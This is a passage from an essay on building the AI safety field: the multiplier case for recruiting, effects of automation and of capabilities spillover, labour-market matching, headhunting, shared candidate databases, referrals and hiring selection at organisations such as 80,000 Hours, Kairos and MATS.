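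She calls it the naive case and says it depends on how good the persuader's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Most of her evidence is about persuasion. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, for instance, 60 percent of respondents listed a programme or organisation funded by her team among the top four influences on their careers.

Bergal says she has no rigorous method for valuing the direct work given up, so she relies on intuition. In 2021 she divided her time between technical research and capacity-building grants, and came to think that the capacity-building team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She has since become more positive about technical grants because the opportunities have improved. Her view draws on long experience of both, but she works for the team whose grants she is defending.

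The argument also requires that the friend would not have entered the field anyway, and that there is useful work for them that nobody nearly as good would otherwise have done. When a field has many junior researchers and few supervisors, a new junior researcher may simply displace another.

80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff. Nearly 1,000 people reached by its courses now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them 10 percent more likely to join the field, that is equivalent to nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. The 10 percent is an assumption, and the total scales with it. At 1 percent, the total would be about ten careers, or 1.4 per staff member. Both figures count people who joined the field rather than posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, so they cover only part of what *c* measures.

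Projects that strengthen organisations increase the time existing staff can spend on safety work more than they increase the number of people entering the field. For example, an operations lead can free senior researchers to supervise more people. This gain probably ends if the operations lead leaves, whereas someone persuaded to join the field may work in it for decades. But the gain can begin within weeks, and the senior researchers already know the field.

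### If everyone builds the field

The multiplier argument seems to apply to the friend as well. If recruiting one person is better than doing direct work, the friend should also recruit someone instead, and so should the next person. If everyone follows this advice, nobody does the work that lowers the risk.

The regress stops once we account for the time remaining. Suppose someone is choosing how to spend this year, and work on AI risk can make a difference for only six more years. Direct work contributes one year of work. Fieldbuilding adds *m* extra recruits who each work for the remaining five years, contributing 5*m* years in total. Fieldbuilding is therefore better if *m* is more than 0.2, or more than one extra recruit for every five years of fieldbuilding. With only 18 months left, each recruit could contribute just half a year, so the fieldbuilder would have to add more than two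 people in a year. As time runs out, more people should switch to direct work.

Recruiting also gets harder as more people do it. The first fieldbuilder at a university can talk to students who have never heard of AI safety, while the tenth will mostly meet students who have already made up their minds about it. The case for fieldbuilding is therefore about the value of adding one more fieldbuilder, and most people could still be right to do direct work. Few people currently choose fieldbuilding. The leaders 80,000 Hours spoke to broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should switch to it, and that good fieldbuilders are very hard to hire.

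Some people can do both direct work and fieldbuilding. The scheme of contributors, contributions and coordination came with a proposal for "fractional movement building", in which technical experts might spend 10 percent of their time building the field and less experienced researchers 25 to 75 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Bergal that people in direct work should spend more of their time on fieldbuilding, because each kind of work helps the other.

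Switching to fieldbuilding full-time takes more time away from other safety work. Bergal thinks many people now joining larger organisations, such as GovAI, the UK's AI Security Institute or Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead a top fieldbuilding organisation and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, agreed that anyone with that ability should strongly consider it, but said he didn't know how many of these people had it.

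Research loses the most when the people who move into fieldbuilding can supervise others. If a senior researcher who oversees three juniors leaves to run a fellowship for aspiring researchers, the field gains graduates but loses three of the supervised places they need. It loses much less if a junior researcher leaves to do the same job, since there are plenty of others. In Bergal's experience, programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, unlike written or filmed content. If so, fieldbuilding does not have to take the field's best researchers.

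The move can also be hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours says that people generally find it easier to go from direct work to fieldbuilding than to go back, partly because employers outside the field may not recognise what a fieldbuilder has done. One reader of Bergal's post suggested that funders offer a kind of insurance, paying $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to people who tried fieldbuilding, failed and could not find another decent job. The reader expected few claims to last long, because most claimants would soon find work.

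### Whether the work comes in time

The faster AI advances, the more it matters how long a recruit takes to become useful. When Kairos began in 2024, it estimated that the most talented people it supported would need one to three years to have an impact. That would be too slow if AI advanced quickly, so Kairos considered shifting its support away from people early in their careers. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for university groups.

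If the period that matters lasts three more years, a recruit who needs two years to become useful contributes for one year, while one who needs seven months contributes for about two years and five months, well over twice as long. If the period lasts ten years, the faster recruit contributes for only about 18 percent longer. The revision therefore matters most to people who expect very advanced AI soon.

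The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, which Kairos says might mean the top 10 percent in SPAR, its mentorship programme, and the top 30 percent in Pathfinder. Kairos thinks the change is mainly due to people feeling more urgency, and mentions some who have dropped out of university or left well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

Kairos's range may also understate how long the process takes. Among people who finished a programme nine months ago, anyone who has already started work in the field took less than nine months, and those who will take longer have not started yet. Data on recent participants can therefore make the process seem faster than it is unless the analysis accounts for people who will start later, and Kairos does not explain how it calculated the range. The range also measures only the time until people start a job, which is earlier than when they do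 useful work in it.

Automation could reduce the value of a recruit even if training is quick. The employers interviewed by MATS Research expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers already got more out of AI tools than juniors did, because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more day-to-day experiments.

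Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this is happening quickly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help about 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports uneven results, with the agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking training runs but failing at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

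Anthropic's models are also improving faster, at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation that used internal company data. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

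A senior researcher might give a junior one tasks that take about two to four hours. If an agent can do half of these tasks, the senior has less reason to take on a junior, and the field was already not short of juniors. More funding could strengthen this effect. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or more than half a million dollars over a working year. Few AI safety nonprofits could have spent that much on each researcher in the past, but with the donations now in prospect, some may be able to, and they might prefer it to hiring and training several newcomers.

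Some early-career training is still worthwhile despite automation. Some of tomorrow's supervisors can only come from today's juniors, although this matters less if the important decisions come before they are ready. New people can also use AI to learn faster. And much of the work that organisations need is not research. 80,000 Hours thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills used in fieldbuilding are hard to automate and will probably become more valuable. The same is probably true, at least for a while, of the skills needed to advise a minister or persuade two organisations to cooperate.

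Planning a training programme around what agents do badly today would be risky, because their success rate on OpenAI's research tasks doubled in seven months. On this evidence, a two-year programme for junior machine learning engineers looks like a poor investment. A project that places experienced managers this year is much less exposed to this risk, because they can start work before the technology changes much.

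### Whether safety training speeds up AI

Many people who train in AI safety could also work on making AI systems more powerful, and some do. Safety research itself can make models more useful and easier to sell. In 2023, MATS responded to criticism that programmes like it were contributing to AI development. It said that most of its participants were already graduate students in technical subjects and would probably have worked in AI anyway. Its grants were also far smaller than the pay for an industry internship, which put off people who were mainly interested in money.

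MATS also estimated that adding one typical MATS participant to safety work would offset the harm from adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did unimportant work and safety had more easy problems left to solve. On this estimate, a programme that produced one of each would do far more good than harm. The estimate was only a judgement, and MATS made it when AI companies were far smaller than they are now.

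The argument came up again in 2026, when Kairos announced a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A commenter asked how Kairos would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. The organiser of a university AI safety group replied that Kairos selects people who care about the outcome and also supports policy work. The organiser added that safety is more neglected than capabilities, so training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, and that Kairos's actual ratio was much better.

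The commenter thought this missed the point and gave an example. Suppose AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and many people want the capabilities jobs because they pay well. If a programme trains equal numbers of each, does AI progress speed up or slow down?

How much a fieldbuilding programme speeds up AI depends on whether companies need safety research to make progress, perhaps because customers will not buy models that misbehave. Suppose they do need it, that there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and that whichever group is scarcer relative to this nine-to-one ratio limits the speed of progress. If a programme trains one more of each, high salaries soon attract another eight capabilities researchers. The totals are then 909 and 101, and AI advances 1 percent faster. The result would be the same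 if the programme had trained only the safety researcher, because companies could have hired all nine extra capabilities researchers.

Faster progress also cancels the gain in safety research. There are 1 percent more safety researchers, but dangerous AI arrives correspondingly sooner, so they do the same amount of work before it comes as 100 people would have done without the speedup. Governments also have less time to act. On MATS's exchange rate, the extra safety researcher is worth five to ten capabilities researchers but has brought in nine, so the net effect is roughly neutral at best.

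Suppose instead that companies' progress does not depend on safety research. Adding one safety researcher and one capabilities researcher raises the number of capabilities researchers from 900 to 901, so AI advances only about 0.1 percent faster. The amount of safety research done before dangerous AI arrives goes up by about 0.9 percent. In this case the university organiser is right, and even a one-to-one ratio helps.

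Real jobs fall between these two cases. MATS Research found that some staff at AI companies build safety measures into products, and have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work helps sell the product. Someone who tests models for a government or drafts legislation does much less to speed up the companies, and may slow them down. A programme's effect on the pace of AI therefore depends on which jobs its participants take, not just on how many work "in safety". The ratio of people will also become a poorer guide as AI agents do more of the research.

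The commenter thought Kairos's other fellowships looked more straightforwardly good. Another suggestion in the thread was a serious programme to encourage people to leave their jobs if they come to think they are making things worse. It came with a warning that the field does not have a good record of this.

A few people may also matter more than all the rest. The critic who replied to Kidd said that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. Kidd was thinking of organisations such as Redwood, METR and GovAI. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety world that sold training data or environments to AI companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic expected many more such start-ups within a year or two. Comparing the number of organisations doesn't settle the argument, because a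 single leading AI company could have more effect than 150 small nonprofits. Bergal's personal best guess is that the benefits of past work have probably outweighed even serious harms, such as those caused by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud.

### Growing too fast

Kidd wants the field to grow by 10 to 100 times in eight years. To grow tenfold, it would have to grow by about a third every year. Applications to join MATS have been growing by 80 percent a year, and applications from mentors have more than doubled annually, but the number of researchers working in the field has been growing by only 25 percent a year. At that rate, the field would be about six times as large after eight years.

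The usual worry about such growth is that it lowers standards. Kidd replies that programmes and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that even if the average researcher gets worse, the total amount of good work will probably rise. His critic argues that some rejected applicants will stay around, work out what the selectors are looking for and imitate it, which makes every application, reference and interview less informative.

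Kidd and a critic drew opposite conclusions about MATS. The programme accepted 33 percent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 percent in the summer of 2025, and Kidd said that measures of participants' technical ability had risen steadily. The critic answered that growing pressure from applicants would produce the same fall in the acceptance rate. He also thought that half of recent participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival, which Kidd said did not match his own experience.

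Part of this dispute is about what quality means. Kidd accepted that more of MATS's mentors now care mainly about how well participants carry out research and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he thought this was good. Participants may well have become better at machine learning while knowing less about the reasons for the work. Knowing less may not matter much for someone who will run experiments under close supervision, but it matters more for people who will lead organisations or choose which projects to fund, since their mistakes affect everyone who works for them.

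A single organisation can also grow too fast. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its grant, and it planned to have 18 by the end of the year. At least three-quarters of the 12 had been there less than a year, and they were about to train the next six while starting several new programmes. One commenter warned Kairos to be ready to fire people afterwards, because otherwise its leaders would no longer know how to run it. The commenter was most worried that Kairos was taking on too much and overestimating how well it could tell whether each new programme was working.

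## Matching people to vacancies

Matching helps employers and suitable candidates find each other. It differs from training, which gives people skills they lack, and from selection, in which an employer chooses among the candidates it has found. Kairos, for example, had ten jobs open when it announced its grant. To fill them, it needed suitable people to hear about the jobs, and it had to notice those people among the other applicants.

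Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, made a similar distinction when it proposed what became Animal Advocacy Careers, a careers service for people who want to work for animal charities. It suggested experiments in finding applicants, training them and sorting them into suitable roles. Finding and sorting are both forms of matching. They can help an employer within weeks, because the candidates can already do the job, but they can't increase the number of people able to supervise research.

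### Why vacancies and suitable candidates coexist

Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides won the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for their work on markets with search frictions, where buyers and sellers have to spend time and effort finding each other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Illustrated information* on the prize explains that these frictions are why a labour market always has some vacancies and some unemployed people at the same time. A think tank may spend months looking for a policy analyst while a civil servant who would do the job well has never heard of the think tank.

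The matching function describes this process in a single formula. It gives the number of jobs that employers fill in a period, based on how many people are looking for work and how many vacancies there are. Petrongolo and Pissarides (2001), in *Looking into the Black Box*, write its simplest form as:

*M* = *m*(*U*, *V*)

*M* is the number of jobs filled, *U* is the number of unemployed people looking for work and *V* is the number of vacancies. Without frictions, *M* would simply be the smaller of *U* and *V*, much like the output of the research group that had too few supervisors. With frictions, it is lower. Most studies of national labour markets find that a more specific version fits the data well:

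*M* = *A* × *U*ᵅ × *V*¹⁻ᵅ

Here *A* measures how well the market matches people to jobs, and α measures how strongly hiring responds to the number of job seekers. Petrongolo and Pissarides consider 0.5 to 0.7 a plausible range for α.

Suppose a field has 100 suitable people looking for work and 25 vacancies, with *A* = 0.2 per month and α = 0.5. Employers then fill 0.2 × √(100 × 25) = 10 jobs in a month, leaving 15 vacancies unfilled and 90 people still looking. If conditions stay the same, a vacancy lasts 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 months on average, and a search for work lasts 100 ÷ 10 = 10 months. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

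| Change | Jobs filled per month | Average time to fill a post | Average time to find a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.5 months | 10 months |
| Twice as many suitable people | 14.1 | 1.8 months | 14.1 months |
| Twice as many vacancies | 14.1 | 3.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Matching 25 percent better (*A* = 0.25) | 12.5 | 2 months | 8 months |

Training another 100 people helps employers but makes each person's search longer, because more people compete for the same jobs. Better matching shortens the wait for both employers and candidates.

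The formula is only a rough guide to AI safety. Economists estimated it for whole countries, and Petrongolo and Pissarides say that no theory convincingly explains why it should take this form. *U* leaves out many of the people AI safety employers most want, because they already have jobs and aren't looking. It also leaves out unsuitable applicants, although employers have to spend time turning them down. SPAR, Kairos's mentorship programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Strong applications also increased, but more slowly. *A* could therefore fall as a field becomes popular, because good candidates become harder to pick out.

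### Job boards and career advice

Job boards address the simplest obstacle, which is that candidates don't know which jobs exist. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that its board listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024, which users clicked on about 960,000 times. That is about 175 clicks per vacancy, up from 81 in 2020.

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job, grant, volunteer project or other opportunity through its job board in 2024. It thinks the true number could be up to three times higher, because people take time to find jobs and often don't report back. Even then, the board would have filled fewer than 8 percent of its listed vacancies, some of which were outside AI safety.

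Employers gave a more favourable picture when 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about the board. The survey revealed about 181 more placements, according to the *Half-year update*. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 21 percent of the top candidates had come through the board. But the board was sending more weak candidates than in 2024. This is a predictable drawback of a public list, which also makes applying easier for people with little chance of getting the job.

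Career advising takes much more time per person. Applicants who get a call discuss their plans with an adviser, who may introduce them to someone or suggest a specific job to apply for. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. Users rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 on average, but a high rating doesn't show that anyone found a better job.

Because the number of advisers limits the number of calls, 80,000 Hours has built a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls and explore jobs. However, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026) reports a French trial in which a digital coach had no effect on employment over 18 months. The researchers suggest that such tools may need to recommend specific jobs as well as give advice. 80,000 Hours may avoid this problem because its chatbot is in the same portal as its job recommendations.

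Animal Advocacy Careers offers similar services and counts 105 roles filled at animal charities in its first five years, but this total doesn't show how many the charities would have filled anyway. Its job board has listed around 600 to 700 jobs at a time since 2021, because animal charities have not been creating many more. With *V* fixed, improving *A* has a limited effect, and Animal Advocacy Careers has started to look for useful jobs outside charities.

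### Headhunting

Headhunters start with a vacancy and look for people to fill it, including people who haven't applied. 80,000 Hours ran a headhunting service from 2018 until January 2021, then paused it because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. By the time it restarted the service in 2023, there were more jobs in AI safety and 80,000 Hours knew more people who might fill them. It also expected very advanced AI sooner than before, which made quick results more valuable.

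A search has four main steps:

1. A hiring manager explains what the job requires.
2. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people and produces a list.
3. A headhunter checks and improves the list.
4. The hiring manager contacts anyone who looks promising.

As of its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours did not try to persuade candidates to take a job, nor did it help employers assess them. That year it cut the human work on a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. But by the end of the year it was moving its effort back to searches done by a person with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent lists of candidates for the most important organisations were worth more than many good ones.

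The service has grown quickly. According to De Santis of 80,000 Hours, it ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and hiring managers contacted its suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, or about 11 times per search.

Far fewer people have ended up in jobs. By the 2025 review, the service had run 491 searches since its restart and knew of 24 placements in which it had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. Fifteen of the placements were from 2025. 80,000 Hours says these 15 roles would probably have stayed empty otherwise, because the employer was not already considering the person, who had not applied by another route. This shows that the employer would not have hired that person without the service, but it might still have hired someone else.

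De Santis puts the total since the start of 2025 at more than 40. A more useful measure of how well the searches work is how often the person hired was on the list 80,000 Hours sent. *Talent Database Lead*, an 80,000 Hours job advertisement from the summer of 2026, estimates the chance at one in six. About half of the people hired were never in its database, and for the most important searches the share is closer to two-thirds.

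If half of the eventual hires are in the database and a sixth are on the list, about a third are in the database but left off the list. 80,000 Hours says it often doesn't know enough about people's experience and interests to see that they would fit. Better records and searching could at most triple the share of hires on its lists, from a sixth to a half. To go further, it would have to add people it doesn't know about, which is why it was advertising for someone to run the database.

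The one-in-six figure also probably overstates the service's influence. If employers filled all 187 posts from that quarter, about 31 of the new hires would have been on a list, which is a lot compared with about 40 placements since the start of 2025. Some hiring takes months and some employers never report the result, but the gap is probably also due to people on the lists who had already applied or were known to the employer.

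Good headhunting also requires an employer that knows what it wants. When Animal Advocacy Careers tried headhunting, many charities either had not defined the job clearly or changed their requirements halfway through. In 2023, participants in Charity Entrepreneurship's research training programme reviewed Animal Advocacy Careers. They found high demand for its recruitment services but were sceptical that the services worked. Charity Entrepreneurship had helped to found Animal Advocacy Careers, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh.

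### Runners-up and shared databases

Many good candidates are already known to some organisation in the field, but not to the one that needs them. An employer that has filled a post may have several strong runners-up it can't hire. If the runners-up agree, it can pass their names to another employer, which then has less screening to do. The second employer still has to check that they suit its job, since someone who came second for a research post may have no interest in running a fellowship.

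Matching people to vacancies currently takes a lot of work. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), the director of Frame, a programme for people who communicate about AI safety, wrote that getting names from another organisation's applicant pool took several steps, even though everyone in the pool had agreed to share their details. The candidates then had to apply to Frame and answer many of the same questions again. There are also many pools to ask about, and the *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* names about ten, including those of BlueDot Impact, GovAI's fellowship and High Impact Professionals, a group for people changing careers.

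Kairos is building a shared database, Talent Commons, to solve this problem. Fieldbuilding programmes and employers add information about their participants and applicants, which other organisations can search for people to hire or invite to a programme. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations*, a job advertisement, lists MATS, GovAI and Horizon, which places fellows in policy jobs, as the kinds of programmes that will use it. Another listing, on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board*, adds 80,000 Hours and mentions access controls for sensitive career data. Kairos hopes to later let people apply to several research programmes with one form, and to track what happens to the participants of fieldbuilding programmes.

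Candidates have to consent to their information being shared. They can see everything in their profile, add to it and leave the system at any time, which should make errors easier to correct. But applicants to a competitive fellowship may feel pressure to consent because they worry that refusing will count against them, unless the programme makes it clear that it won't. If profiles contain mentors' assessments, mentors who know that candidates will read them may also leave out doubts they would mention in a private call.

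In September 2026, Kairos was testing Talent Commons with several fieldbuilding organisations in the United States and expected to expand it soon. Kairos does not seem to have published results since, so people outside the pilot cannot tell how many people are in the database or whether anyone has found a job through it.

A shared database could also cause what economists call congestion. If every employer searches it for the same qualities, they will send most of their messages to the same few visible candidates and compete for them, while others hear from nobody. Kairos could reduce this by showing employers how often others had recently contacted each person.

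### A randomised trial of recruitment help

No one seems to have run a randomised trial of headhunting in AI safety, but there is a large one from ordinary companies in France. In *Are Active Labor Market Policies Directed at Firms Effective?*, Algan, Crépon and Glover (2020) worked with the French public employment agency and 7,438 small and medium-sized firms. They randomly chose half the firms, and from September 2014 the agency's counsellors called or visited them to offer free recruitment help. For each job, the counsellor agreed up to five requirements with the firm, screened candidates and passed on no more than five to ten. For six and a half months, counsellors did not approach the other firms, but still helped any that asked.

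The firms that counsellors approached posted 24 percent more permanent vacancies with the agency than the others, and hired 10 percent more registered jobseekers on permanent contracts. That is about one extra permanent hire for every 22 firms approached (0.046 per firm), or about 170 across the trial. Most of the extra hires seem to have lasted, since the number of hires who stayed off the unemployment register for at least a year rose by about as much. The firms did not appear to be hiring them in place of unregistered candidates, or just hiring sooner than they had planned.

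Other results were weaker. Across all contract types and jobseekers, Algan and colleagues could not detect an increase in hiring, partly because the many very short contracts made the data noisy. The extra vacancies were more often for low-skilled work. Firms in the trial also posted relatively fewer vacancies with the agency after the campaign ended, perhaps because some of them didn't like the candidates it had sent. Algan, Crepon and Glover (2019) registered the trial about five years after it began, so we can't tell from the registration whether they chose their outcomes in advance. But permanent jobs were the service's main aim, so they were a natural outcome to measure.

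The help seems to have worked mainly by reducing how much screening firms had to do. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Recruiting Services on Firms' Job Postings and Hiring in France*, firms received fewer but apparently better applications. An AI safety organisation with 670 applications for one job could benefit similarly, particularly if senior researchers would otherwise read them. The effect in France also varied with how well the agency already knew the firm, which suggests that recruiters need to understand the organisations they serve. *Filling vacancies*, another study of French employers, found that private agencies were better at filling skilled vacancies, so a specialist recruiter might do better in AI safety than a general one.

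Recruitment help can benefit one employer or candidate at the expense of another. *Do labour market policies have displacement effects?* (Duflo and Crépon, 2013) found that a French programme for jobseekers had little net benefit, because participants took jobs that other people would otherwise have got. This displacement was greatest where jobs were scarce. Simulations by Algan and colleagues suggest that when the help goes to employers, firms take candidates from each other most when candidates are scarce.

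It therefore makes sense to help whichever side is in short supply. AI safety has plenty of junior researchers and few jobs for them, so helping employers screen applicants should achieve more than coaching one more applicant. For a senior supervisor job, a headhunter does the most good by finding someone who works outside the field, and a database is least likely to include such people.

### Personal referral

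AI safety employers often ask people they trust for recommendations instead of searching widely. In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism community, respondents named personal connections most often as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, followed by 80,000 Hours, which 34 percent named. This suggests that careers in this community depend a lot on whom people know, though the question was not specifically about getting a job.

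Referrals are popular for good reasons. A former supervisor has watched a candidate work for months and knows things a CV doesn't show, such as whether they finish projects or ask for help when stuck. People who recommend someone also put their own reputation at risk. A referral takes almost no effort, while a public advertisement might bring in hundreds of applications to review. An organisation that can train only one or two new people a year is sensible to value this information highly.

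The disadvantage of referrals is that they favour people who are already well connected. Suppose a hiring manager asks five colleagues for names, and each colleague independently has a 10 percent chance of knowing a certain insider and a 1 percent chance of knowing an equally good outsider. The chance that at least one of them knows the insider is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. For the outsider, it is about 5 percent, so the insider is about eight times as likely to be suggested, even though the manager hasn't treated anyone unfairly.

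Experienced people from other fields are among those who miss out. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who found moving into AI safety more complicated than any of their previous career changes. Some of this difficulty came from the subject and the jobs they wanted, so better connections would not have removed all of it. But the field is short of experienced managers, and people like these might fill the gap.

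Employers can also use referrals to find candidates outside their usual networks. 80,000 Hours offers £750 or $1,000 to anyone who introduces a person it then hires, but only if it was not already aware of that person. This still favours people who know someone connected to 80,000 Hours, though it rewards those contacts for considering a wider range of people.

Kairos wants Talent Commons and its own matching work to make referrals depend less on chance. In its advertisement for a head of talent operations, Kairos says that good matches should not depend on "whether someone thinks to ask Neav", who works on matching there. A database would let any employer find someone who did well in a programme but didn't make friends with the people who hire. It would also keep information about candidates available after the staff who knew them had left.

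Talent Commons would do much less for people who have never joined a programme or applied for a job in the field. It gets its information from organisations that already work in AI safety, so it starts with the people those organisations attracted. A hospital finance director would be missing from it because nobody in the field knows them, which is also why nobody would think to recommend them.

The database's search results could also repeat the old bias. If a profile shows that someone attended MATS or has praise from a well-known researcher, employers may look at those first, and an AI system could learn to do the same. The hospital finance director might then sign up and still appear far down the results. Letting employers search by what people have done, such as managing a budget of a certain size, would give outsiders a better chance. Kairos could check whether this works by counting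 how many people hired through Talent Commons had no earlier connection to their employer or its staff.

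## Helping organisations choose whom to hire

If the hospital finance director comes up in a search and applies for a job, the employer still has to recognise, among the applicants, that this person could do it. This step, called selection, can fail even when many good people apply.

In the summer of 2026, a fieldbuilder who was placing senior operations staff looked into 27 searches for such staff at AI safety organisations. Only seven had led to a hire in the previous six months, though a few more did the month after. Many of the searches had attracted hundreds of applicants. In the most extreme cases, a team of fewer than ten had one person working full-time on the search for months.

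### How much a large pool of applicants helps

Personnel psychologists have a standard formula for how much an employer gains by selecting someone instead of picking an applicant at random:

gain in performance = *r* × *i* × *s*

- *r* is the validity of the selection method, meaning the correlation between the scores it gives people and how well they would do the job. It is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they are perfect.
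- *i* is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen person's score is above the average applicant's, in standard deviations.
- *s* is the spread, or the standard deviation of performance among all the applicants.

In an invented example, the average applicant would score 50 for job performance, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds would score between 40 and 60. The employer hires whoever gets the highest selection score. If there are 100 applicants and their selection scores follow a bell curve, the top score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the selection method has a validity of 0.25, the expected job performance of the person hired is 50 + 0.25 × 2.5 × 10, or about 56.

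| Applicants | Selection intensity | Expected performance at validity 0.25 | Expected performance at validity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 55 | 59 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 56 | 63 |
| 670 | 3.1 | 58 | 66 |

An employer who uses the better method on 20 applicants does slightly better than one who uses the weaker method on 670. About one in five of the people the weaker method chose from a pool of 670 would be worse than the average applicant. Reading those 670 applications at five minutes each would take 56 hours.

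The table assumes that the 670 people are on average as good as the 20, which is often untrue because AI has made applying so easy. Employers told Linnik and Ismaili that the number of applications no longer indicated real interest and that written answers no longer showed whether someone could think clearly. Some CVs matched the job description too closely to be genuine. One recruiter had phoned applicants who could not discuss the experience on their own CVs. AI therefore makes the pool larger and the first stage of selection less valid.

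### Competence, context and mission alignment

Employers in AI safety usually look for competence (the ability to do the work), context (knowledge of the field, its arguments and its organisations) and mission alignment (commitment to the organisation's goal). "Alignment" here does not refer to the technical problem of aligning AI systems.

A hypothetical candidate for chief operating officer of an AI safety think tank has run a refugee charity for ten years and grown it from 15 staff to 80, but has never worked on AI. Her competence is fairly easy to check, since the charity has published accounts and her former staff can describe what she was like as a manager. She has almost no context on AI safety. Her mission alignment is unknown, because she may care a lot about a danger she only recently heard of, or she may have applied because the job looks interesting.

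A director applying for a job may give a thin answer when an interviewer asks which risks from AI matter most. She has read little, but she may still care about the risks. A student who has spent two years in reading groups would answer fluently, but might still leave for a job at twice the salary or be unable to manage a budget. A better test of the director's commitment would be to give her some reading and talk to her again a week later to see how much she had done with it.

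Linnik and Ismaili's first study, based on seven interviews with six people and one written response, found that employers disagree on which of these qualities to put first. Some put mission alignment first, because a new colleague can learn about the field but is unlikely to become committed to it. Others put competence first, and thought that anyone who applies for a job in AI safety at current salaries has already shown some commitment. That argument will weaken if new donations allow organisations to pay more. Linnik and Ismaili warned that hiring managers may mistake a candidate's unfamiliarity with the field for low alignment. Nobody has tested which approach leads to better hires.

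80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* gives three reasons why employers want context:

- Senior staff make judgement calls and sometimes stand in for the leader. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money differently from an ordinary charity.
- People do better work, and enjoy it more, if they believe in the organisation's mission.
- Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit and takes time to absorb, and busy staff hesitate to spend time teaching it.

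The first reason is strong for some jobs and weak for others. As chief operating officer, the charity director might have to decide how much to spend before the next grant arrives, or whether to work with an AI company, and she could get these decisions wrong if she didn't know the field. She would need very little context to set up payroll or write a parental leave policy. 80,000 Hours agrees that employers ask for less context when a job is well defined, such as building HR or IT systems. But the fieldbuilder who studied the 27 searches thought many organisations wanted excellent knowledge of AI safety even for specialist operations jobs that didn't require it.

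The second reason is really about mission alignment, so an employer should assess it separately. The third depends on how long it takes to learn the context. One of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees described a senior professional with no experience of AI safety who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Another thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle as a research manager. Both views are plausible, since a newcomer can learn the main arguments in a few weeks but will take longer to learn whose judgement to trust in a technical dispute.

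Context is also the only one of the three qualities that an employer can reliably teach. If employers require it from the start, candidates have to learn it in their own time, which is easier for students than for people with children and a demanding job. Requiring it may still be sensible for a small team without enough supervisors. 80,000 Hours notes that some organisations now teach context to new staff through reading groups, conferences and mentoring.

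### Whether employers are wasting good candidates

Thirteen professionals told Linnik and Ismaili that moving into AI safety was complicated and that they had trouble finding out what employers wanted. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what was in them. Someone with ten years' experience of developing products was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build.

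Seven of the wider group of 18 experienced professionals could no longer justify the effort. Several said they got little or no feedback after a rejection, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described it badly or had applied at the wrong time.

The fieldbuilder who studied the 27 searches had expected to find few senior operations people with both context and commitment. After speaking to about 100 people, about 40 of whom had more than ten years' experience, the fieldbuilder changed their mind. Many of the senior people had taken several courses and knew the arguments well, yet employers had turned them down. Some never got past the first stage, even for junior jobs, and others reached the last stage but were told they didn't fit the organisation's culture.

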